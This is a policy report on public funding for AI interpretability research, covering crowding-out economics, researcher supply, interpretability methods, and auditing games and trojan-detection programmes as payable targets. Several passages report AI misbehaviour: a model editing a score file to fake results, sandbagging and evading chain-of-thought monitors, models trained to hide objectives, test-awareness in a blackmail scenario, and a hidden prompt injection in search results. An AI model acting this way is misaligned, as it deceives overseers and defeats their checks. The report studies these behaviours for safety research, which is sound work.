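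Philanthropists fund work that has no customers. In early 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) invited proposals for technical research on AI safety and expected to spend about $40 million. Several of the 21 research topics it listed were in interpretability, so the field was likely to receive only part of that money. Public grants could displace philanthropic grants as well as corporate ones, although a foundation that stopped funding interpretability would probably spend the money on something else worthwhile.

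None of this shows whether spending is too low. Watney inferred a market failure from the fact that interpretability, robustness and security had not kept up with models' fast-growing capabilities. But interpretability may be a harder problem. If so, it could lag even if companies were spending a sensible amount on it, and a large public programme might not close the gap. Comparing interpretability spending with total investment in AI does not help either, since nobody has argued that spending on understanding a technology should be any particular fraction of the cost of building it.

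Kratsios and Vought's fiscal 2028 memo applied the warning about abundant private capital to the Genesis Mission, so it isn't a ban on AI research elsewhere. Even if the warning applied more widely, interpretability might or might not count as an area with abundant private capital, because AI as a whole attracts enormous sums but interpretability receives a small and unknown share of them.

The memo contains a better test a few pages earlier. Kratsios and Vought say the government's advantage lies in research whose benefits are distant, widely shared and hard for a private investor to capture. They also require any agency that wants to expand later-stage development significantly to explain why the work would not happen without federal support. An agency could apply the same test to every interpretability proposal. A tool that helps a developer debug its own model would probably fail, because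 the developer or a company like Goodfire has reason to build it. General methods, replications of published results and careful reports of techniques that did not work would be more likely to pass. Private spending on these probably does fall short, but this is inferred from incentives, and nobody has measured the gap.

### Whether public money adds to the total

Economists call the extent to which public money causes research that would not otherwise have happened "additionality". It is hard to measure because governments and companies both tend to fund promising fields. If public and private spending rise together, the public spending may have caused the private spending, or both may have followed the same scientific breakthrough. Several economists have found ways to separate these explanations, but none of them studied interpretability.

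At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), committees score applications for medical research funding, and each institute funds the applications assigned to it in order of rank until its budget runs out. Applications just above the cut-off are about as good as those just below, so a research area that happens to have more of them just above it gets a windfall that has little to do with its promise. In *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues (2019) compared areas with larger and smaller windfalls between 1980 and 2005 and counted the private patents that followed.

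An extra $10 million in NIH funding for a research area led to about 2.7 more company patents. To detect crowding out, this count included every private patent in related science, whether or not it cited NIH-funded work. If companies had withdrawn as public funding grew, the total would have stayed flat. Instead, it rose by slightly more than the number of patents citing NIH-funded papers, which went up by 2.3. About half of the resulting patents were for diseases other than the one the grant was meant to address.

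The estimate is imprecise, with a margin of error running from about zero to a little over five patents. A second method, which compared changes in funding within areas without relying on the cut-off, gave a more precise estimate of 3.2 patents but protected less against the effect of everyone pursuing the same breakthrough. Patents also don't measure spending, and Azoulay and colleagues acknowledge that companies could patent more while investing less if public science made their own research more productive.

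The result is hard to transfer from medicine to interpretability. A drug company can patent a molecule that it develops from public science, so public science makes its own research more profitable. An AI company that reads a good university paper on interpretability has no obvious equivalent, and may simply leave the research to universities. The NIH also turned away applicants who were nearly as good as those it funded, so a windfall could put them to work at once. It is much less clear that interpretability has such applicants waiting.

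### Defence contracts and the national accounts

Moretti, Steinwender and Van Reenen (2019), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, used wars and changes of government instead of grant scores. Defence research budgets rise and fall for military and political reasons, and aerospace always gets more of the money than textiles. This let the economists predict changes in each industry's public research funding that had little to do with its commercial prospects.

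The data cover 26 industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, over 23 years. In the 2020 revision of the paper, a 10% rise in government-funded research in an industry raised companies' own research spending there by about 5% the following year. Among roughly 12,500 French firms, a 10% rise in a firm's subsidies raised its own research spending by only about 1.2%, and the margin of error just includes zero.

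The results look inconsistent when converted into money. Moretti and colleagues calculate that an extra public dollar brings in $6 of private research in the average industry. For American aerospace in 2002, they attribute $1.9 billion of private research to $3.0 billion of defence research, or about 64 cents per dollar. Both figures use the same percentage effect, but the average industry had far more private research for each public dollar, so a 5% increase in private research was worth more relative to public spending. Applying the percentage to interpretability, where private spending probably exceeds public spending, could also produce a large multiplier, but it would mean very little because it would mostly reflect the existing ratio of private to public spending.

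The public money in this study went to private firms. When the economists added government money for universities and public laboratories to their analysis, they found it had no significant effect on companies' research. An interpretability programme run through the National Science Foundation would mostly fund universities, so the defence evidence gives little reason to expect companies to change their own spending in response.

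Defence contractors may also invest because a firm paid to research a fighter jet can reasonably hope to sell the jets later. Moretti and colleagues found that military spending on things other than research did not predict private research, but they could not completely rule out this explanation. Interpretability researchers have no comparable customer yet.

*The Returns to Government R&D* (Fieldhouse and Mertens, 2023) estimates returns across the whole economy. It uses the postwar appropriations of five large federal research funders to identify major funding changes that did not look like responses to economic conditions, then follows what happened over the next 15 years. The December 2025 version puts the average return on nondefence research at between 140% and 210%.

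A rough calculation shows where such a figure comes from. On their estimates, raising the stock of nondefence public research by 1% raises business output by about 0.06%. That stock is worth about 3.9% of GDP, so adding 1% to it costs about 0.039% of GDP. Dividing 0.06 by 0.039 gives about 1.5, so an extra dollar of public research adds roughly $1.50 to output each year while the knowledge remains useful. This return appears much higher than that of most other public investments.

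The effect on private research investment was more modest. Private research capital rose by at most 20 cents for each extra dollar of federal nondefence research capital, so public money mostly added to the total but didn't attract much private money. After a rise in defence research, private research capital first rose by as much as 85 cents per dollar and later fell by up to 88 cents. The increase that Moretti and colleagues found one year after defence money arrived may therefore be temporary.

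Fieldhouse and Mertens provide good reason to doubt that public research money generally displaces private money, but much less reason to expect a return of 140% from interpretability. Their average covers everything from Moon landings to cancer biology, and NASA accounts for most of the extra nondefence spending. Interpretability is far too small a field to appear in the data, and its return could be much higher or lower. The productivity gains also became clear only eight to 15 years after the money was appropriated.

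### A field short of researchers

Goolsbee (1998), in *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, pointed out that most research spending goes on salaries, and that the number of scientists responds only weakly to pay. Using American wage data, he found that government research spending raised scientists' pay significantly, particularly in defence-related fields such as physics and aeronautical engineering. Because some of the money raises pay instead of producing more research, conventional estimates of what research policy achieves could be 30% to 50% too high.

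Higher pay also affects employers who receive no public money. Goolsbee, quoted in *rerouting the pork barrel*, an article on technology subsidies, gives the example of computer manufacturers, which have to pay their electrical engineers more when the government funds research elsewhere. Public money can therefore reduce private research even if no company decides to leave research to the government.

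Some invented numbers show how much this could matter in a small field. Suppose companies employ 100 interpretability researchers at $500,000 each, for a total of $50 million, and the government adds $10 million for salaries. If enough qualified people were available at that salary, the government would hire 20 of them and the companies would keep their 100.

If nobody new could enter the field and the companies kept their budgets fixed, the government's $10 million would raise pay to $600,000 without adding any researchers. About 83 of the same 100 researchers would work for the companies and about 17 on public projects.

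The truth is probably somewhere in between. If each 1% rise in pay attracted 1% more researchers, pay would rise to about $548,000. The government would employ 18 people, the companies would be down to 91, and the field would have grown by nine or ten researchers rather than 20, because about half of the money would have gone to higher salaries instead of additional researchers.

Moving a researcher from a company to a university has some value even if the total amount of research stays the same. The researcher will probably publish more and may train students, but may also lose access to the most capable models. The government should be clear that it is paying for a different kind of research rather than more research.

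Moretti and colleagues offer some grounds for optimism. In their data, public research funding was associated with a larger increase in the number of research workers than in their average pay. But these are simple correlations, and most of the corresponding estimates based on defence budgets were too imprecise for a firm conclusion. An industry can also recruit from other industries and from abroad more easily than a narrow speciality can find people who already have the skills it needs.

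No official statistics count interpretability researchers or record their pay, so the shortage is partly a guess. It is plausible because many of the same people could help train large models, and the companies that train those models pay extremely well. People can enter interpretability from machine learning, physics or neuroscience, and short programmes such as MATS, which pairs newcomers with experienced AI safety researchers, already help them do so, but experienced supervisors take longer to train. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that the number of researchers in the economy rose about three to eight years after nondefence appropriations increased, then fell back, probably because the extra funding did not last. A sudden increase in interpretability grants would therefore probably go largely into higher pay during its first year or two, and a steady programme that also funded doctoral places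 and computing time would lose less of its money this way.

An agency could find out fairly cheaply how serious the problem is by publishing a modest call for proposals, asking specialists to rank the applications, and counting how many were strong. If it had to reject strong proposals from people who would otherwise work on something else, a larger budget would probably buy more research. If most of the strong applicants already worked on interpretability at AI companies, a larger budget would mainly give them more bargaining power with employers.

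## Whether more money would produce usable results in time

A government that found enough researchers could still get its results too late. People who call interpretability urgent make three claims: powerful AI systems that nobody understands are moving into work where mistakes have serious consequences, these systems are improving faster than anyone's understanding of them, and extra funding would narrow that gap. They have argued for the first two at length but have mostly assumed the third.

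### The race in Amodei's essay

Amodei made the best-known version of the argument in *The Urgency of Interpretability* in April 2025. He thought AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027, and found it basically unacceptable for people to know nothing about how such systems work. He wrote that Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

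In the same essay he bet that the field would have a reliable way to diagnose problems in very advanced AI within 5 to 10 years (2030 to 2035). The goal and the bet are nearly the same, so he probably hoped for 2027 but expected the later range. The Federation of American Scientists memo cited the range but left out the 2027 goal, which made the gap look wider than in the essay.

The claim that the systems are capable is now easier to support. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, its *Safety overview* (2026) warned that the model, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The claim that opaque systems are taking over high-stakes work is harder to support, and Amodei partly argued the opposite. He wrote that companies keep AI out of many financial and safety-critical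 uses because they cannot set limits on its mistakes, and that laws requiring an explanation for mortgage decisions rule it out altogether. Where such caution holds, opacity keeps society from getting the benefits of a useful technology rather than causing accidents.

Amodei wanted other AI companies to spend more on interpretability and academics to join the field. He wanted governments to require companies to disclose their safety practices. He also wanted limits on chip exports to China, which he thought could give democracies a lead of a year or two to use for interpretability work. He did not ask for public research money, so anyone who cites his essay in support of a federal research programme is adding a step to his argument.

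If the White House put interpretability into its next budget memo, in mid-2027, most of the money would probably reach laboratories in 2029. That would be too late for Anthropic's goal but early enough to affect what happens between 2030 and 2035. Results that arrive late would still be useful, because companies will presumably keep releasing models after the first one that matches human experts.

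### Sparse autoencoders

Whether more money would help also depends on whether the research works, and the field's most popular method of recent years has a mixed record. A neural network represents far more concepts than it has neurons, the small units that make up its layers. It therefore stores concepts as patterns across many neurons, with each neuron contributing to many patterns. Researchers call this superposition, and it is why they learn little from studying neurons one at a time.

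A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network meant to separate the patterns in the model's internal activity. It represents a snapshot of that activity as a mixture of entries from a very large dictionary, then rebuilds the snapshot from the mixture. Researchers train it to rebuild accurately while using only a few entries at a time, which is why it is called "sparse". If this works, many of the entries correspond to something a person can name.

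Anthropic found more than 30 million such entries, or features, in Claude 3 Sonnet and used another AI system to label them. When its researchers strengthened the feature for the Golden Gate Bridge, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. But Amodei thought that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts, and he admitted that a gap remained between this science and any practical value.

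In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues on Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested whether sparse autoencoders were useful in practice. They compared them with linear probes, which are about the simplest tool available, for detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those used to build the detector. To make a probe, a researcher records a model's internal activity on labelled examples and fits a single weighted sum that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. The probes did better and cost much less, and the team made fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

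*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) reached a similar conclusion. Averaged across datasets, probes built on sparse autoencoders did worse than ordinary logistic regression in every setting tested. The autoencoders had also seemed good at exposing misleading correlations and poor-quality data, but simple methods did about as well. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the same researchers admit that promising early results had repeatedly misled them, and that the autoencoders' advantage disappeared whenever they looked hard for a strong alternative. These results are not fully independent of those described above, since Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda, who leads DeepMind's language model interpretability team, worked on both.

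These results count against sparse autoencoders, an expensive way of looking inside a model, but not against looking inside in general, because linear probes also read internal activity. A probe can find only what somebody has already thought to label, though, and researchers had hoped that sparse autoencoders would find problems nobody was looking for. The 2025 tests provide less evidence about that use, and Kantamneni and colleagues did not rule out that the method would prove useful for other tasks.

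For a public funder, the misleading early results are as worrying as the final scores. An agency that renewed grants because of encouraging papers would have kept funding sparse autoencoders, and would have learned of the problem only if it had also funded a test of the cheap alternative.

Later in 2025, the DeepMind team described a broader change in its goals. It would start from specific safety problems rather than try to reverse-engineer whole networks, and it would judge its methods by whether they helped on measurable tasks.

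### Reading steps that a model does not write down

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., Anthropic, July 2026) is the best recent evidence that the field can produce usable results. The 2025 tracing work had followed a few computations, such as how a model got from Dallas to Austin or chose a rhyme before writing the line leading up to it, and researchers had to find most of these circuits by hand. Gurnee and colleagues wanted a quick, general way to read the intermediate steps that a model works out without writing them down.

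They call their tool the Jacobian lens. Each layer of a language model passes a long list of numbers to the next. The researchers took the list at one layer and calculated how a tiny change to each number would alter the list at the final layer, both at that point in the text and at every later point. They averaged these effects over a thousand passages, because in any one passage a pattern might favour a word for reasons peculiar to that passage. The result is a table showing what a pattern of activity generally disposes the model to say. (A Jacobian is a table of such small effects.)

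The model already has a table, *W*, that converts the final list of numbers into a score for each word in its vocabulary. If *h* is the activity at a layer and *J* is the averaged table, the scores are *W* × *J* × *h*, apart from some rescaling. Sorting the scores gives a readable, ranked list of words.

The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 complete the sentence "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens showed it partway through the model's layers. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8. In another test, they replaced "France" with "China" in the same way, and the model changed its answers about the capital, language, continent and currency to match.

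They also tested whether the patterns the lens can read account for most of the effect on the model's answers. They split the model's internal representation of each concept into a readable part, which typically accounted for only 6–7% of the variation, and the remainder. Then they asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Swapping in the readable part of a different sport put that sport among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, while swapping in the remainder at the same strength did so in 5%.

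Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports an experiment in which researchers removed all the readable patterns. The model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its multi-step reasoning dropped to near zero. A safety auditor would mostly want to read that kind of reasoning, and it seems to depend on a small part of the model's activity.

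### What the lens can do for an auditor

Anthropic tried the lens on a staged test in which a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never blackmailed the executive, but the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything. When Anthropic suppressed these and related patterns, the model threatened blackmail some of the time. Its good behaviour may therefore have depended partly on recognising the test. If so, such tests can make models look safer than they are.

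In another case, from Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, auditors asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. While it typed the false values, the lens showed "manipulation". Anyone who looked at the file could have caught the edit without the lens, so the result is more useful as evidence that the model had not simply misunderstood the task.

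*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects comments on the study from outside experts invited by Anthropic. Nanda's contribution is the most useful for judging the method. His team repeated the core experiments on an open-weight model, Qwen 3.6 27B, and found broadly similar effects. The poetry and arithmetic tests failed to replicate, which Nanda thought might be due to his team's mistakes or to the weaker model. He was also cautious about the blackmail result, because suppressing "fake" may simply stop the model from writing that the scenario is fake, and not writing this could itself affect what the model does next.

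Nanda was most impressed by a case in which the lens showed "injection" and "fake" as the model read some search results. The results contained a hidden attempt to manipulate the model, which Nanda wrote that he would not have suspected on first reading. He expects the lens to be good at suggesting explanations of odd behaviour and less good at confirming them. He also expects many false positives, and would not be surprised if the lens were no help in any given investigation, but he said that basically no existing interpretability technique is reliable enough to avoid these problems. He called sparse autoencoders useful but limited, a more favourable judgment than his team's 2025 results might suggest, and put the lens in the same category.

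Anthropic calls the lens an imperfect tool. In its basic form, it can find only concepts that correspond to a single item in the model's vocabulary, and nobody yet knows what determines which concepts enter the readable part of the model's activity. The lens is progress since Amodei's essay, but it is still far from reliably detecting most problems in a model, and 2027 is less than three months away.

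The lens was also cheap to build. Nanda's team built theirs from 25 short passages, and a version for a model with 397 billion parameters took about an hour on eight high-end chips, although they did not check that version carefully. A university group could afford this, so access to closed models is a bigger obstacle to this kind of research than the cost of computing.

### The case against reverse engineering

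Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and Laura Hiscott made a more general objection in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, May 2025). They think the field is pursuing an impossible goal, because a large model's abilities come from an enormous number of weak, overlapping associations, and any explanation short enough for a person to follow will leave out most of what matters. Scientists who study weather or brains face the same problem and look for regularities at a higher level. Hendrycks and Hiscott recommend doing the same with AI, for example by finding broad patterns of activity that correlate with honesty and adjusting them.

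Defenders can accept much of this. Amodei wrote that the race is not all-or-nothing, because each advance makes it easier to diagnose a model's problems. A doctor can use a scan without explaining every cell. The 2026 results also suggest that the complexity is uneven, and that researchers could learn a lot about a model's deliberate reasoning from the small part of its activity that the lens can read.

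That reply is limited because over 90% of the model's activity lies outside the part the lens can read. A model could carry out a harmful habit as automatically as it follows grammar, and the lens might show nothing unusual. An auditor who trusted the lens would then be worse off than one who had no lens and tested more widely.

Hendrycks and Hiscott's preferred approach also involves reading and changing a model's internal activity, so it counts as interpretability as this report uses the term. They disagree with the field mostly about which internal methods to fund. An agency does not have to settle that dispute. It would do better to invite proposals to solve a stated problem using any internal method than to center its call on circuits or sparse autoencoders.

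### When written reasoning becomes less informative

Developers can find out why a model did something more easily by reading the reasoning it writes before it answers than by examining its internals. As long as this text is fairly complete, internal methods add little. But OpenAI reported in September 2026 that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Astra had more control over what it wrote and was less likely to include incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade its monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught.

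Most of these findings come from tests in which OpenAI told Astra to hide. In OpenAI's other tests, Astra broke safety restrictions less often than the earlier model. OpenAI still saw the results as further evidence that auditing methods that do not rely on written reasoning are needed.

Model design may make this worse. Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass activity through the same layers repeatedly, so the model can do more work before it writes a word. According to Fortune (2026), several safety experts worried less about Astra than about other companies copying and extending the technique until nobody could follow their models' reasoning.

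Internal methods would then be more valuable, but might also be harder to develop. Nanda thinks reading written reasoning will not work forever and wants internal methods as a backup. He also warns that tools that translate internal activity into words may fail on models trained to reason at length without words, because those models' internal patterns could drift away from human language. A programme whose grants arrive in 2029 would have to study whatever designs companies use by then, which is a reason to fund people who can adapt and to be wary of a five-year plan built around a tool from 2026.

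### What else the money could buy

Even the Federation of American Scientists fellow wrote that a strong safety strategy needs outside evaluations and control measures as well as interpretability. Evaluations and control measures can both produce something useful within months. A new set of tests will at least reveal some failures, while an interpretability project can take three years and produce a method that performs worse than logistic regression.

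Developers can also fix some problems without understanding them. If a model flatters its users, developers can train it on better examples and measure whether it flatters them less. But testing and training cannot easily reveal a problem that nobody thought to measure, or show that a model behaved well only because it recognised the test. The case for publicly funding interpretability is strongest where it does these things, and much weaker where a linear probe or a larger set of tests would do the same job.

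Interpretability might also make AI more capable and widen the gap it is meant to close. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would try to use it commercially to gain a unique advantage over its competitors, much as Bau and his colleagues had predicted. Supporters who want American firms to lead will welcome this, but it should concern those who support the research because they think models are improving too fast.

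In the July 2026 study, Gurnee and colleagues turned findings about a model's internals into a way of changing it. They trained the model only on what it should say if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect on its choices. The model then behaved less dishonestly in the same tasks when nobody interrupted. They describe the technique as general-purpose, and a developer could presumably also try it to make a model more persistent or better at selling.

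No published work shows how much interpretability has sped up AI progress, but its contribution is probably small compared with that of more chips and data. A funder could reduce the risk of speeding up progress by favouring research that finds faults over research that improves performance, but researchers often cannot tell in advance which kind they are doing.

Using the tools to train models carries a related danger. If a developer trained a model until "manipulation" no longer appeared in the lens, the model might be honest, or it might manipulate people in a way the lens cannot detect. Auditors could guard against this by keeping some of their methods out of training.

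### If AI systems do the research

The case for spending now also depends on who will do the research in a few years. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) tested how well AI agents could correct ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Each agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, proposed a training method, used it to train a small open-weight model for about half an hour on one chip, received a score and tried again. Five agents worked on each behaviour for up to two days.

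On all ten problems, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on a test the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Anthropic reported that on deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one, while human researchers closed 20%.

The comparison favors the agents because their figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts, while the 28 researchers had up to eight hours each and could not revise their ideas after seeing a result. Still, an agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the chips, and the researchers earned $150.

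None of this was interpretability research, because the agents changed models' behaviour through training and did not have to explain anything. Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because a benchmark could show whether a fix had worked. They cite a warning that automated researchers can be dangerous where flawed human judgment would let their mistakes through. Interpretability currently relies largely on such judgment. An agent could quickly write a thousand plausible explanations of a model's behaviour, and people would have no easy way to tell which were true.

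AI agents already help with the parts of research that are easy to check. Nanda's team found that a coding agent could reproduce the lens fairly well from a draft of the paper, although they recommend checking its work. If this continues, routine research will become very cheap, and a government that has committed its whole budget to salaries will have overpaid. Good tests, access to models and experts who can recognise a wrong explanation would become more valuable because the agents would depend on them. Public money spent on these now would probably hold its value better than money spent on hiring more people to run experiments.

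### What a $100 million programme would have to achieve

A $100 million interpretability programme would be modest, since Goodfire alone reportedly raised more than that in February 2026. The following estimate of when it would pay for itself uses invented figures. Suppose there is a 10% chance over the next decade of an AI accident costing $200 billion, and that usable interpretability tools would halve that chance if they arrived in time. The tools would then prevent an expected loss of 5% of $200 billion, or $10 billion. The programme would pay for itself if it raised the chance of getting the tools in time by one percentage point, for instance from 20% to 21%.

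That is too generous, because the government could spend the money on something else. If spending the same $100 million on other research would bring $300 million in benefits, the programme would have to raise the chance by three points to do as well. If the programme also sped up AI development enough to increase the chance of the accident by a tenth of a percentage point, it would add an expected loss of $200 million, and the required rise would be five points.

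| Cost of the accident | Expected value of usable tools | Rise needed to cover $100 million | Rise needed to match other research | The same, if the programme adds 0.1 points of accident risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $1 billion | 10 points | 30 points | 32 points |
| $200 billion | $10 billion | 1 point | 3 points | 5 points |
| $2 trillion | $100 billion | 0.1 points | 0.3 points | 2.3 points |

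The calculation leaves out discounting. It also leaves out any benefit from wider adoption of AI, which would lower the required rise, and treats the accident as the only harm the tools could prevent. If half the money merely raised salaries or replaced private spending, the other half would have to produce the whole rise.

If the worst plausible accident costs $20 billion, it is hard to believe that $100 million would improve the odds enough. At $200 billion the programme looks like a reasonable gamble, though nobody has evidence on whether $100 million would raise the chance by one point or five. At $2 trillion the programme's cost hardly matters, because almost all of the required 2.3 points is needed to offset the small assumed increase in accident risk. People who support the research because they fear a catastrophe should therefore care more about its effect on AI capabilities than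 about its budget.

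## What result a government could pay for

The $100 million calculation assumed that somebody would be able to recognise usable interpretability tools. An agency that gives grants can leave that judgement to reviewers, who may change their minds from year to year. An agency that has promised a prize or a purchase has to decide on a particular day whether a team has earned the money, and the losing teams may sue. Pull funding therefore depends on a payable target, a precisely defined test result that triggers payment.

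A target that a government pays for has to be measurable, hard to reach without real progress, and close to what the public wants. Two honest judges could disagree about whether a team had made "a major advance in understanding language models," so that target is not measurable. "Ten thousand labelled features" is easy to count, but Anthropic had an AI system label millions of them, so a team could meet the target by buying computing time. A full account of how a tiny network adds two numbers might be measurable and difficult, but it would not make a hospital's chatbot safer.

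None of the 2025 proposals discussed above includes a result that a government could pay for. Researchers have since tried versions of several of these proposals. The most developed version tests whether auditors can find a flaw that someone has planted in a model.

### Finding a planted flaw

In an auditing game, one team trains a model to misbehave in a specific way, and auditors who do not know what the team did try to work it out. Because the team planted the flaw deliberately, judges can check the auditors' findings against it.

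Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known game in 2025. Their model had learned to chase high scores in training instead of doing what its developers intended, and they had also trained it to conceal this. Three of four teams found the hidden objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). But all four teams examined the same flawed model, so the game could not show how often they would have reported a flaw in a harmless one.

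The UK's AI Security Institute included harmless models in its own auditing game, described in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025). Two of the five models deliberately underperformed on some tests, and the other three had only distracting habits, such as overusing double negatives. After 160 person-hours, the auditors had classified one model correctly. They missed one of the underperformers and accused all three harmless models. After another 80 hours, in which they were allowed to retrain the models, they got two of the five right, while tossing a coin for each model would have got 2.5 right on average.

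Sheshadri and colleagues built a larger test that others can repeat. They gave each of 56 copies of the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as inventing citations or quietly favouring Russia's interests, and trained it not to admit the behaviour. An AI agent then investigated every copy 16 times with each set of tools. It identified the behaviour in 35.5% of runs using ordinary chat alone and in 58.0% with the best tool.

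The agent's success rate depended heavily on how the behaviour was planted. Averaged across tools, the agent succeeded in 51.3% of runs on copies that had learned their behaviour from documents describing it and had received the weaker of two kinds of training against confessing. It succeeded in 22.2% of runs on copies that had learned from example conversations and had received the stronger kind. A government that set a pass mark of 50% could therefore make it fairly easy or nearly impossible to reach through a technical choice that few officials would notice.

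An auditor could also pass some versions of this test without understanding the model. In AuditBench, the agent succeeds if any of its ten guesses about a model is right. Anyone who knew the published list of 14 behaviours could pick ten at random and succeed 71% of the time. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (2025) describes a small game in which auditors had to say which of two nearly identical networks was compromised. One type of method was always right when the auditors had hints, but an auditor of a commercial model has neither hints nor an uncompromised copy to compare the model with.

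### What the government has already tried

The closest government precedent is TrojAI, which began in 2020. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, paid teams to detect trojans, which are hidden flaws that appear only when a model's input contains a certain trigger. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports that the programme's testers built 19,264 models, about half of them with trojans. NIST ran each team's software on models the team had never seen, using machines cut off from the internet. The government can evidently run a blind test on a large scale.

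Some of the software computed simple statistics from a model's parameters, such as averages and extremes, and compared them with those of known clean and compromised models. This could identify a compromised model without revealing what the trojan did or what triggered it. It worked best on small models and much less well on large ones.

Teams also improved their scores without detecting more trojans. In the early rounds, each team's software reported a probability that a model was compromised, and NIST scored it using cross-entropy, which penalises confident mistakes heavily. Rating a clean model 90% likely to be compromised added 2.3 points to the penalty, while rating it 99.9% likely added 6.9. Teams learned to cap their stated confidence and spent a lot of time adjusting probabilities. The programme eventually switched to a measure that depends only on how well the software ranks compromised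 models above clean ones. A research programme can change its scoring, but an agency that did so after announcing a prize would probably face a dispute.

Even a perfect score could be misleading. In one round on language models, four teams told clean models from compromised ones without error, but that test set had only 12 models, and NIST had included only trojans that worked more than 95% of the time. When the evaluators ran the same software on less reliable trojans, the worst result was close to random guessing. In an earlier round, on question-answering models, the software handled weaker trojans much better.

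### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

Planted flaws may be easier to find than natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that training a model on one narrow behaviour changes a small, readable part of its internals, whereas a flaw that arises in ordinary training may be more spread out. Reese and colleagues found that trojans were much easier to detect when the testers had adapted a single existing model, because the detection software could look for what had changed.

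But planted flaws could also be harder to find than ones that arise on their own. Taylor and colleagues point out that a team trying to fool auditors can train a model to underperform without writing out any reasoning about it. A model that learned to underperform by itself might leave more evidence, although it might also resist investigation in ways nobody planned.

The TrojAI evaluators also found "natural trojans", weaknesses that models had learned from misleading patterns in their training data, such as associating cows with grass. An attacker could exploit some of these just like planted trojans. In any test that includes supposedly clean models, an agency that counted a report of a natural flaw as a false alarm would penalise an auditor for doing what the public wants.

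High scores on planted flaws are therefore decent evidence about flaws of the same kind and weaker evidence about others. Real audits can't be scored the same way because there is no answer key. Anthropic investigated Claude Opus 4 for flattery and hidden goals before releasing it, as *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes, but nobody could calculate what share of the model's flaws the auditors had found. An agency could make its test more like a real audit by asking developers for old versions of their models with flaws that they discovered later, although entrants might already have read about the most interesting cases.

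### Benchmark scores

A benchmark is cheaper to run than an audit. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) proposed one with a private test set and four tasks, including arithmetic and grade-school science questions. In one part, a method has to find a circuit, which here means the set of connections that matter most for a task such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary".

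To score a circuit, the evaluators leave it alone and replace the activity in the rest of the network with what a different sentence would have produced. They then measure how strongly the model still favours the right answer:

faithfulness = (circuit alone − nothing left intact) ÷ (whole model − nothing left intact)

Suppose the whole model favours the right answer by 4 points, the circuit alone by 3, and a network with no connections intact by 0. The circuit's faithfulness is then 0.75. The evaluators repeat this for circuits ranging from 0.1% of the connections to all of them, so a method scores well if it reproduces most of the behaviour with few connections.

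The second part tests whether a method can find where a network represents a given concept. Sparse autoencoders did no better than individual neurons, consistent with the disappointing results of 2025. The best method, like a linear probe, could find only concepts that researchers had specified in advance.

The benchmark is measurable and difficult, but it is not very close to what the public wants. A list of connections is not an explanation, and some of the best methods found circuits by optimising the list directly. The largest model in it has 8 billion parameters, and the smallest got none of the addition questions right. Mueller and colleagues caution that researchers who keep studying the same tasks may improve only on those tasks. An agency could reasonably use such scores to compare methods cheaply, but it would be unwise to release a large sum based on them.

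### Predicting failures before release

The public would benefit most directly from auditors who could predict how a model will fail before anyone relies on it. An auditor could give the agency sealed predictions, which the agency could open after a year of use to count how many had come true. DARPA's *AI Forge*, the guide to a joint programme with the National Science Foundation and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, asks for interpretability methods that let operators predict a model's behaviour in critical settings. It also warns that today's static benchmarks do not credibly predict real-world performance, partly because a capable model may recognise that it is being tested.

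An auditor could meet a badly written version of this target by predicting obvious failures, such as a chatbot sometimes inventing a citation. If a model fails on one request in a thousand, an auditor who always predicts success will be right 99.9% of the time. The agency would have to agree on a list of serious failures in advance and compare the auditor's predictions with those of someone who had only tested the model from outside. It would also need the developer's records of how people used the model. A sensible developer would fix a fault as soon as it heard the prediction, so the predicted failure would not occur.

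The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* avoids the wait. Entrants build software to judge whether a language model's answer to a mathematical olympiad problem is robust or depends on a spurious pattern. The organisers have checked this themselves by altering the problem. If the rules let entrants alter problems too, entrants could copy this check without looking inside the model.

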